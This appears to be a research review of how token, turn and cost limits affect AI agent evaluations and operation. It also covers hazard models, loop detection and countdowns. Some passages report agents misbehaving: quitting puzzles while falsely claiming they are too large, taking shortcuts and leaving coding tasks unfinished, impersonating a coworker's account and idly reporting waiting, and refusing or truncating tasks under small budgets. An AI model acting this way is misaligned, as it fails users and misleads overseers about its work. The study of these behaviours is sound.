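Evaluators have to check again for each new agent whether the token limit is lowering its score. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the original limits were 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever software ran them. METR plotted each agent's score against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR tested that agent again with a limit of 32 million tokens.

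A limit can also be high enough for one generation of models and too low for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr makes a similar point about PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research. The best models of early 2025 stopped improving after a few hours, so it was reasonable to give them less time than the human participants, but the post predicts that models from April 2026 could make good use of much more time.

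It is also hard to tell when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues call it a plateau if the last doubling of the budget adds points at a rate of less than one per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. With 60 FrontierMath runs per model in each feedback condition, a single success after the 5-million mark adds 1.7 points, so the curve counts as still rising. On TerminalBench, with 430 runs, it takes two late successes. The strict threshold helps detect late successes, but chance can easily change whether a curve counts as flat.

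After single runs plateau, more tokens can still help if the evaluator uses them for additional runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens succeeded 41.7% of the time. With the same budget divided between ten runs, at least one succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath the gain was only about three points, and ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget was above 9 million tokens.

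Finally, an agent may stop before it reaches the limit. joelbkr mentions PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the limit would not help these agents. The bounds from censored runs (those cut off by the limit) would not reveal the problem either, because these agents stopped on their own.

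METR's July 2026 note compares ways of reporting results when scores depend on spending. An invented example with two agents shows how they differ.

| Spending per task | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $10 | 45% | 45% |
| $100 | 46% | 60% |

Agent A is better on a $1 budget, but Agent B is better on a $100 budget. Their plateau scores can't be compared yet, because Agent A levels off at about 46% while Agent B is still improving. The evaluator could instead fix the score and compare costs. Both agents need $10 to solve 45% of the tasks, but there may be no cost to compare at 60%, which Agent A may never reach. METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. This measure uses the whole curve of score against spending, but it has no finite value if the agent is better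 at every budget. The note does not recommend one measure for all purposes, and publishing the curve avoids the choice.

### The case for low limits

Low limits make evaluations cheaper, and some evaluations would not be possible without them. A benchmark's developers may need thousands of runs, and joelbkr accepts that many developers cannot afford a large budget for each run.

An evaluator can decide how much to spend by using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. Irregular proposed it as a guide to whether a task is economically feasible for an agent. As the limit increases, the cost per success starts high, because very short runs rarely succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra money goes mainly to runs that will fail anyway. UK AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, but the success rate there can be well below its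 plateau. If a $2 limit leads to an average cost of $1.50 and a 30% success rate, each success costs $5. If a $10 limit leads to an average cost of $4 and a 50% success rate, each success costs $8. The $2 limit is more economical, but it gives a score 20 percentage points below what the agent can achieve with the $10 limit.

A fixed limit also allows comparisons over time. UK AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens in its main series of time horizons, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It says that without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the cap has only postponed the need for harder tasks. Because newer models gain more from larger budgets on these tasks, the series probably also understates the pace of progress.

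If an operator will run an agent with a $2 cap, the relevant score is the one measured at $2. Testing with a higher limit would make the agent look better than it will be in use.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack, and developers may add safeguards if its score passes a threshold. In these tests, too low a limit makes the model look safer than it is. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold it had seemed well below.

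The bounds show when the limit could change the decision. In the example at the start of this section, the score was 40% and could have been as high as 70% without the limit. If the threshold for safeguards is 35%, the model has already crossed it and longer runs are unnecessary. If the threshold is 75%, the model would be below it even if every stopped run had succeeded. If the threshold is 50%, the test does not show whether the model would reach it without the limit, but a report that gave only the score would suggest that the model was below it.

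The upper bound applies only to the tested agent and procedure. Someone misusing the model could build better tools for it or make many attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But not everyone can afford 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve are informative, because the expensive end shows what well-funded groups could achieve and the cheap end shows what everyone else could. UK AISI notes that falling prices gradually bring the first group's abilities within reach of the second.

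To judge whether a limit affected a result, readers need to know what the limit was and how many runs it stopped. Evaluators often don't report this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

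## Does a long run mean a failing run?

A limit does little harm if the runs it stops would have failed anyway. SWE-agent's developers reasoned this way in 2024, when their agent's failed runs were longer and cost more than its successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found the same pattern in three coding agents, whose failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. But a run can be long because the agent is failing or because the task is hard, and a limit is a good response only when the agent is failing.

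### Long runs and hard tasks

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

They first compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones. For all 19 agents, the failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Here the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

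An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true.

| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 turns, solved | 20 turns, solved |
| Medium | 50 turns, solved | 40 turns, failed |
| Hard | 70 turns, failed | 60 turns, failed |

The careful agent's failed run took 70 turns, while its successful runs averaged 40. The hasty agent's failed runs averaged 50 turns, and its successful run took 20. Each agent's failures were longer because harder tasks take both agents more turns. But on the medium task, the only one where the outcomes differ, the successful run was longer, because the careful agent takes more turns on every task and solves more of them.

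In the real data, all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks. Successful agents also took more steps than the others on the same task, but the reason is less clear. They often used better models, so the extra steps may not have caused the success. Isolating the effect of length would require several runs of the same task by the same agent, and the researchers had only one run per agent for each task.

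In the invented example, a 45-turn limit would stop the careful agent's successful run on the medium task and let the hasty agent's failing run finish. A 55-turn limit would stop only the two runs on the hard task, both of which failed. So a limit can work for an operator whose tasks vary in difficulty, by cutting off the hard ones. But if a better model could solve the hard task in 70 turns, the 55-turn limit would stop it before it succeeded.

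Runs of nearly the same length can also differ in quality and outcome. On one task that needed a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, both using SWE-agent. Claude made one edit, tested it and solved the task, while GPT-4 introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failure.

### The half-life model

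An operator deciding whether to stop a run needs to know how likely it is to fail if it continues. Survival analysis measures this with the hazard, the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. If 20 of 100 runs fail in the first hour, the hazard for that hour is 20%. If 8 of the remaining 80 fail in the second hour, the hazard has fallen to 10%. A hazard that rose as runs went on would support a length limit.

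Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Ord used METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured the length of each task by how long a human would need for it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time:

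chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

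One possible explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any of them rarely recovers. Ord called the evidence suggestive. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, but Ord had not formally compared them.

If the hazard is constant, time already spent is no reason to stop a run. Suppose the agent with a one-hour half-life starts a two-hour task. Its chance of success is 25% at the start, but 50% if it gets through the first half correctly, because less work remains. However, an agent can make a fatal mistake and keep working for many turns, so a run that an operator sees still going may already have failed.

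### Rising or falling hazard

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. With k at 0.6, an agent that solves half of one-hour tasks would solve about 35% of two-hour tasks and about 63% of half-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, it would solve 25% and 71%.

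Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks, because METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 10% per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 50% per hour. The agent would solve 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treating these figures as a single survival curve would give a hazard of 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that the same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises.

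Repeated runs of the same task provide more information because they show how much tasks differ from one another. Zhao analyzed repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and some evidence of a rising one for several of the most capable models. The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, because in the newer of METR's two data releases it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

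It also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic, with eight attempts at each length. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 attempts, but only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. In a follow-up, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added just 144 tokens. A second model showed a larger drop.

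These were arithmetic problems without tools, so agents on real tasks may behave differently. But the results show that the assumption can fail, and METR's data can't be used to check it because they record only whether each whole task succeeded. It is still unknown whether an agent's hazard rises, falls or stays the same as it works through a task. Evaluators could investigate this by recording whether runs are still correct at fixed points.

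### Human time and turns

Even if the shape of the hazard were known, it would not give an operator a turn limit, because all of these models measure length in human time. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the main researchers on METR's time-horizon work warns that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI is usually much faster than a human.

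The number of turns also depends on how the run goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80. An agent that has used 60 turns could be three quarters of the way through an 80-turn task, or it could have spent three times what a 20-turn task needs, and the hazard per human minute is the same in both cases.

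UK AISI found that tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens, so human time can still help an operator choose limits for different tasks before a run starts. It doesn't show whether a particular run is going well.

### The decisive step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured when runs go wrong by restarting failed runs from many intermediate points. The agent was a simple coding program using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, limited to 100 steps. It attempted 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each. The researchers needed tasks that the agent sometimes solved, because a run on a task it can never solve has no chance of success from the start. Only 21 tasks qualified, and they provided the study's 47 failed runs.

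For each failed run, the researchers reran the recorded commands in a fresh container up to a chosen step, and excluded the run if the results did not match the record. They then gave the agent its original conversation up to that step and let it continue for the rest of its 100 steps. They repeated this at least eight times from each chosen step and used the share of continuations that succeeded to estimate the run's chance of success from there. Around the largest drop in that chance, they ran up to 32 continuations per step. Each failed run required about 331 continuations.

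In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded. At step 6 the agent searched for the wrong part of the code, and from then on none of 32 succeeded. The researchers call the step with the largest drop in success rate the decisive step. It came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return, after which they could be confident that the chance of success was below 15%, came a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. In 60 failed runs by a weaker model, the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through.

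Many failures had no sharp turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. The location of the decisive step is also uncertain. In simulations, the researchers' method came within three steps of the true one less than half the time.

Two other studies also place the decisive error early, but they relied on reading the runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,184 failed coding runs, with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an AI model placed the first fault at a median of 18% of the way through. Reading runs gives weaker evidence than restarting them. When Shen and colleagues checked steps that AI judges had marked as the first mistake, they found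 that about two thirds of those steps had not lowered the chance of success.

A limit that ends a run late therefore saves little of the wasted work. In a failed run of 60 steps, about the average length for the main agent in the restart study, the median values would put the decisive step at about step 17 and the point of no return at about step 23. The 100-step limit would not affect this run, and a limit of 50 would save only 10 of the last 37 steps. A limit of 23 would save all 37, but it would also stop many runs that were going to succeed, because at least half of this agent's runs took 58 steps or more and about two thirds of all its runs succeeded.

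Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of restarting early on tasks where the agent sometimes failed. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the success rate from 44% to 37%. Restarting each failing run at the first point where a fresh start was clearly better than continuing raised it from 44% to 57%. That gain is an upper bound because it assumes that the operator never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Finding those points also took hundreds of continuations per run. Restarting at those points does seem to help, since 39% of 240 actual restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

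### Slow runs and stuck runs

A slow run that is still making progress can have as many turns as a stuck one. Wang and colleagues describe a clear case of a stuck run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker where some code was. It renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

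Simple rules that check for repetition can catch some stuck runs. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that checks everything since the user's last message and can halt the run. It is on by default.

| Pattern | Trigger |
|---|---|
| The same action gets the same result | 4 times |
| The same action leads to an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row |
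| Two pairs of actions and results alternate | 6 cycles |
| The conversation exceeds the context window | Repeated errors, with no number specified |

Other developers and researchers have chosen quite different thresholds. The detector in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* warns at 10 repeats and blocks further ones at 20. It is off by default, and OpenClaw says the most capable models rarely need it. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures. Seah and colleagues counted three identical calls in a row as repetition, and found it in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of the other's. OpenHands and OpenClaw give no reasons for their numbers.

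An agent that repeats an action isn't necessarily stuck. It may be running the same tests after every edit, or checking several times whether a long job has finished. This is why OpenHands compares results as well as actions. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how often the agent has chosen the same action in the same observed state, such as the same location with the same objects in hand.

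### What repetition shows

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result as before. Averaged over six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Loops are a warning sign, but about 40% of runs with one still succeeded, so stopping every run at its first loop would end many runs that would have succeeded. The detectors above wait for more repeats, which should reduce these false stops, though these figures don't show by how much.

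Loops may also be more a symptom of a failing run than a cause. When Chen and colleagues blocked exact repeats by the small model Qwen3-8B, its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. They also found that compaction made loops more common, raising the share of Qwen3-8B runs that looped from 29.0% with full history to 57.3% with summaries.

Breaking loops helped much more in Yu and colleagues' experiments. They used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions without reasoning in words. On its own, Jev completed 77.6% of tasks in a simulated household. When the software replaced each repeated choice with Jev's next-best option, the rate rose to 88.8%. When a language model took over for two actions after each loop, the rate averaged 98.6% across seven language models. Stopping these runs at the first loop would have lost successes that a brief intervention made possible.

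Exact matching also misses loops with small variations. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, warns that its detector misses calls that include a new timestamp each time and text that rephrases the same idea. A developer can partly fix the timestamp problem by specifying which inputs to compare. OpenHands ignores timestamps but compares the agent's stated reasoning, so it would apparently miss an agent that repeated a command with a differently worded explanation each time.

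Many failing agents do not repeat themselves. *Failure as a Process* also classified what agents mainly did once a run was beyond recovery. In 15% of failed runs, they kept repeating the same approach, which accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. In 24%, they kept trying to fix the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. Those fixes may all differ, so a rule that detects identical calls would miss them.

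*TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a method in which a rule flags a possible loop and a language model then reviews the agent's last 24 actions. The model is told to treat changing failures and new hypotheses as progress, and to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. This should prevent some false stops, but it could also let an agent keep fixing the wrong problem, because each new repair may produce a different failure.

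## How do agents perform under fixed and extendable turn limits?

An agent that knows about a limit can plan for it, for instance by testing less or submitting earlier, so the limit can affect even runs that never reach it. Without that knowledge, the agent works as usual until the software stops it.

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, measured how agents perform when they can see how many turns remain. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran three models from the first half of 2025 in an open-source coding agent from ByteDance, their employer. Each model first attempted every task with no turn limit. The researchers then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of that model's own turn counts. About three quarters of the unlimited runs would have fitted within the 75th-percentile limit. After every tool call, the agent received a reminder of how many turns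 it had left.

### Fixed limits with a countdown

The three turn limits were 44, 52 and 63.75 for Claude 4 Sonnet; 19, 28.5 and 44.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro; and 38.75, 49.5 and 66.25 for GPT 4.1. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100 and the total turns and cost for all 100 tasks.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, 5,704 turns, $585 | 63 solved, 3,925 turns, $408 | 62 solved, 5,641 turns, $322 |
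| 75th percentile | 71 solved, 4,958 turns, $447 | 65 solved, 2,808 turns, $129 | 57 solved, 4,695 turns, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63 solved, 4,512 turns, $384 | 52 solved, 2,314 turns, $82 | 57 solved, 4,049 turns, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60 solved, 4,107 turns, $313 | 26 solved, 1,749 turns, $51 | 49 solved, 3,415 turns, $120 |

The 75th-percentile turn limit cut costs by 24% for Claude, 68% for Gemini and 38% for GPT 4.1. Claude solved four fewer tasks and GPT 4.1 five fewer, while Gemini solved two more. Gao and Peng recommend this limit as the best balance between cost and success. At the 25th percentile, Claude and GPT 4.1 lost about a fifth of their successes, but Gemini lost more than half and produced no patch on 63 tasks.

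Gemini's turns fell by only 28% at the 75th percentile, far less than its costs, because a few very long runs had been expensive. Google also charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens. With the limit, Gemini's reported cost matches the lower rate exactly, so it apparently never sent a prompt that long. About $65 of the $278 saved came from avoiding this surcharge, so the 68% cost reduction would not carry over to a model with flat pricing.

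### Why the limit cost so few successes

About a quarter of the unlimited runs were longer than the 75th-percentile limits. Of these 74 runs across the three models, 29 had solved their task. Gao and Peng used the unlimited runs to work out what a silent limit would have done, counting every run over the limit as a failure, but they did not run agents under a silent limit.

| Limit | Claude: silent, countdown | Gemini: silent, countdown | GPT 4.1: silent, countdown |
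|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 63, 71 | 54, 65 | 54, 57 |
| 50th percentile | 46, 63 | 39, 52 | 40, 57 |
| 25th percentile | 24, 60 | 20, 26 | 24, 49 |

A silent limit at the 75th percentile would have reduced successes from 200 to 171. With the countdown, the agents changed how they worked so that they finished in time. They solved 193, and only 10 runs ended without a patch.

Gao and Peng describe one task where Gemini, with the countdown, found the cause of a bug and fixed it in 35 turns. Without a limit, it misread an error message, repeatedly rewrote the same method, and failed after 82 turns, many of them spent on errors it had introduced. They think the limit kept the first run focused. When they repeated each version ten times, Gemini succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it. This fits their explanation, but ten runs of each version are too few to rule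 out chance.

Some of the loss under a silent limit depends on what the software does with unsubmitted work. In this experiment, the software saved a patch only after the agent called a tool to declare the task done, so the agent would lose a fix it had finished but not yet submitted. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist at the limit, so it would probably lose fewer successes under a silent limit.

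*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a limit of 120 commands and a running count of how many they had used, because agents without the count tended to explore until they ran out of commands and submit nothing.

### One extension

Gao and Peng also tested a limit that the software extended once. The agent started with the lower limit. If it ran out before finishing, the software sent a message granting it enough extra turns to reach the next percentile. Claude, for example, started with 52 turns and could receive 12 more.

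| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50th percentile | 63 solved, $384 | 52 solved, $82 | 57 solved, $163 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64 solved, $324 | 55 solved, $78 | 57 solved, $123 |
| Fixed at 75th percentile | 71 solved, $447 | 65 solved, $129 | 57 solved, $198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70 solved, $387 | 64 solved, $98 | 59 solved, $174 |

Agents with an extendable limit solved about as many tasks as agents with a fixed limit at the same maximum, and they cost less to run. The savings were 12% to 24% in the higher pair. In the lower pair, they were 16% for Claude, 24% for GPT 4.1 and only 6% for Gemini. The paper's headline range of 12% to 24% leaves out the Gemini result.

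Apart from any difference due to chance, the saving from extendable limits must come from agents working faster when they believe they have fewer turns. Gao and Peng attribute it to better allocation, because a high fixed limit gives easy tasks more turns than they need. But a run ends when the agent finishes, so unused turns add no cost. If agents ignored the limit they were told, a limit of 52 extended to 64 would produce the same runs as a fixed limit of 64, at the same cost. An extendable limit would therefore save nothing if the agent didn't know about it.

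One of their examples shows the difference in behaviour. Under the fixed limit, Claude was told it had 64 turns. It spent more than 30 of them writing and debugging a test script for 15 classes at once, and ran out before producing a patch. Under the extendable limit, it was told it had 52 turns. It edited the classes one by one, had just finished when it reached the limit, and used the extension to run the tests and submit. In ten repeats, Claude succeeded four times with the extendable limit and twice with the fixed one, a difference that could again be due to chance.

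An operator can also decide on each extension personally, as with the dollar cap that Avilla raised from $0.10 to $5.00, and can lower or remove such a cap. Deciding personally avoids paying automatically for a run that is making no progress, but someone has to be available to do it.

Another option is to give the extra budget to a stronger model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues simulated this in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), using recorded runs on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, tried each task first. If it failed or timed out, the larger GLM-4.7 started again from scratch, without the small model's edits. This used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than giving every task to the large model, with the same success rate. Choosing the model in advance from each task's known difficulty would have saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the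 timeout saved without any prediction. Tasks that needed both models took longer, so the method better suits work that nobody is waiting for.

### Chance, retries and prices

Gao and Peng ran each setting once, so a single task changes the result by one percentage point. Their repeат runs show that the same agent with the same limit may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The gap between 193 and 200 successes could easily be noise, and so could Gemini's gain of two. The cost results are more consistent, since the extendable limit was cheaper in all six comparisons.

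The rules allowed up to three attempts to produce a patch, which could have helped agents that ran out of turns, but the reported totals suggest that these agents didn't get extra attempts. With a limit of 19 turns, three attempts at each of the 63 tasks on which Gemini produced no patch would have taken about 3,600 turns, but Gemini's total for all 100 tasks was 1,749. Either the software didn't retry runs that reached the limit, or the totals leave out the retries, in which case tight limits cost more than reported.

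The researchers turned off caching, so the dollar figures are too high for most real use. Claude's $585.21 is the list price of its 186 million input tokens and 1.8 million output tokens. If 98.6% of the input had come from the cache, as in the runs that Kumar priced, and cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the unlimited runs would have cost about $90 and those with the 75th-percentile limit about $71. The limit would still have saved about 21%, but that would be $19 instead of $138, which might not justify losing four successes.

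Gao and Peng also calculated the percentiles from the same 100 tasks on which they tested the limits. An operator has to estimate them from past tasks, and new tasks may be longer. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build whole code repositories, scores rose steadily as the limit increased from 50 to 200 rounds. They levelled off once the limit was just above the average length of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unlimited runs. A limit of 64 turns, copied from the SWE-bench experiment, would have been much too low for these tasks.

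Run length can also change when the tasks stay the same. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested instructions that told an agent how to work on a codebase, with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. At 50 steps, the more elaborate instructions made results worse. The agent spent its steps reproducing and tracing the bug, as instructed, and ran out before fixing it. An operator who changes the instructions should therefore measure run lengths again.

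### Announcements tested against a placebo

Gao and Peng always paired the countdown with a limit and calculated the results for silent limits, so their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the countdown from that of the limit. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, varied the two independently in 5,835 runs. Their agent repaired short Python functions. In each turn it wrote a complete program and received the number of hidden tests the program passed. The main comparison used the open-weight model qwen3-coder-30B on 136 tasks, with four runs per task in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

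| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no announcement | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but no cap | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap plus an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap plus the budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points over a silent cap, but a placebo sentence of similar length, saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations, raised it by 7.2. The success rate was therefore 2.8 points lower with the stated budget than with the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference: -6.2 to +0.7). A countdown in every turn did no better than an unrelated line in every turn. It is unclear why the unrelated sentence helped, and the researchers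 tried only one.

This contradicts Gao and Peng's result less directly than it seems to. The software tested a full program every turn, so an agent could not run out of budget with a finished fix it had forgotten to submit. There was also no exploration to cut short. Agents can also count turns but not tokens, which is why Nabi and colleagues say turn limits may work differently.

Their placebo raises doubt about the countdown's smaller effects. At the 75th percentile, Claude scored eight points higher with the countdown than with a silent limit, which is about the size of the placebo effect, and Gao and Peng had no placebo. But an extra sentence is unlikely to explain the 36-point difference at the 25th percentile.

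An agent may not finish within a turn limit even when it knows the limit. In *CodeClash* (2025), models edit programs that then compete with each other. The software shows the agent its step count, its spending and the limits on both at every step, but some models still often used all 30 turns.

### Training for a stated budget

Small models in particular may need training before they can use a stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out a person's requests in simulated apps by writing Python. The models saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before the extra training, the larger model successfully completed 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller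 one completed 19%.

Models rewarded only for success used similar amounts whatever the budget. When training also penalised exceeding the budget, they adapted to it, even with budgets they hadn't seen in training and on a different set of assistant tasks. The trained 9-billion-parameter models made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32, so a count of steps understates how much they did under a tight limit.

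Giving no reward for training runs that went over budget led to a success rate 3.3 points below the best method's on average. A negative reward kept agents within budget more often but widened the gap to 6.0 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. Stopping training runs at the budget widened the gap further, to 7.6 points, perhaps because the agents could not learn from what happens after going over budget.

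Ordinary training can make an agent worse under a tight turn limit. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models by trial and error on tasks with a fixed maximum number of turns. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on programming problems.

| Training | With a quarter of the turns | With all the turns |
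|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 56.8% |
| Fixed budget | 31.5% | 66.5% |
| Varied budgets | 45.5% | 66.8% |

The usual training, with a fixed turn budget, mainly improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns and is therefore a disadvantage when turns are limited. Varying the budget during training and telling the model what it was removed this disadvantage. Across four sets of tasks and two model sizes, this method scored an average of 7.5 points higher than fixed-budget training with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points higher with half and 4.0 points higher with three quarters.

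### Finishing too early

An agent may also rush its work when it has plenty of context left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that in the company's coding agent, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and that it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop this, so Cognition added more at the end. Another fix was to enable a million-token window but use only 200,000 tokens of it, so that the model never treated the window as nearly full.

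Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anxious. Anthropic saw it in the same model and responded by periodically starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely did not wrap up early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the fresh starts "dead weight" for that model, which shows that a workaround built for one model can become unnecessary with a later one.

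Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for the same behaviour in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that needs up to 4,095 moves with 12 disks. All the problems fitted within the models' token limits, but in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, the model gave up, claiming the task was too large. The share was 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models raised concerns about length, they overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%. Training on examples without such concerns more than halved the behaviour. These were single answers to a puzzle, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's low share would not have predicted the trouble Cognition had with it in long agent runs.

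Some newer models still act early when they manage their own context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models decided when to compact their history. When instructed to wait until it had used 85% of a 128,000-token budget, Kimi first compacted at a median of about 84%. Without the instruction, Kimi compacted at 29% and Claude Opus at 16%. Compacting early doesn't end a run, but it can discard information that the agent needs later.

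A stated budget can also make an agent stop early. Anthropic warns that if a task budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, do a reduced version of it or stop partway. If an operator's code resends the full history and also subtracts past usage from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up sooner than it needs to.

Anthropic suggests measuring token use without a budget, then setting the first budget at the 99th percentile, which is much looser than Gao and Peng's 75th. A budget that only 1% of runs would exceed saves few tokens by itself, but it is unlikely to make an agent stop a task early. A limit at the 75th percentile makes many agents change their approach, which helped in Gao and Peng's experiment but could hurt with a model that tends to give up.

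### Announced and silent limits in evaluations

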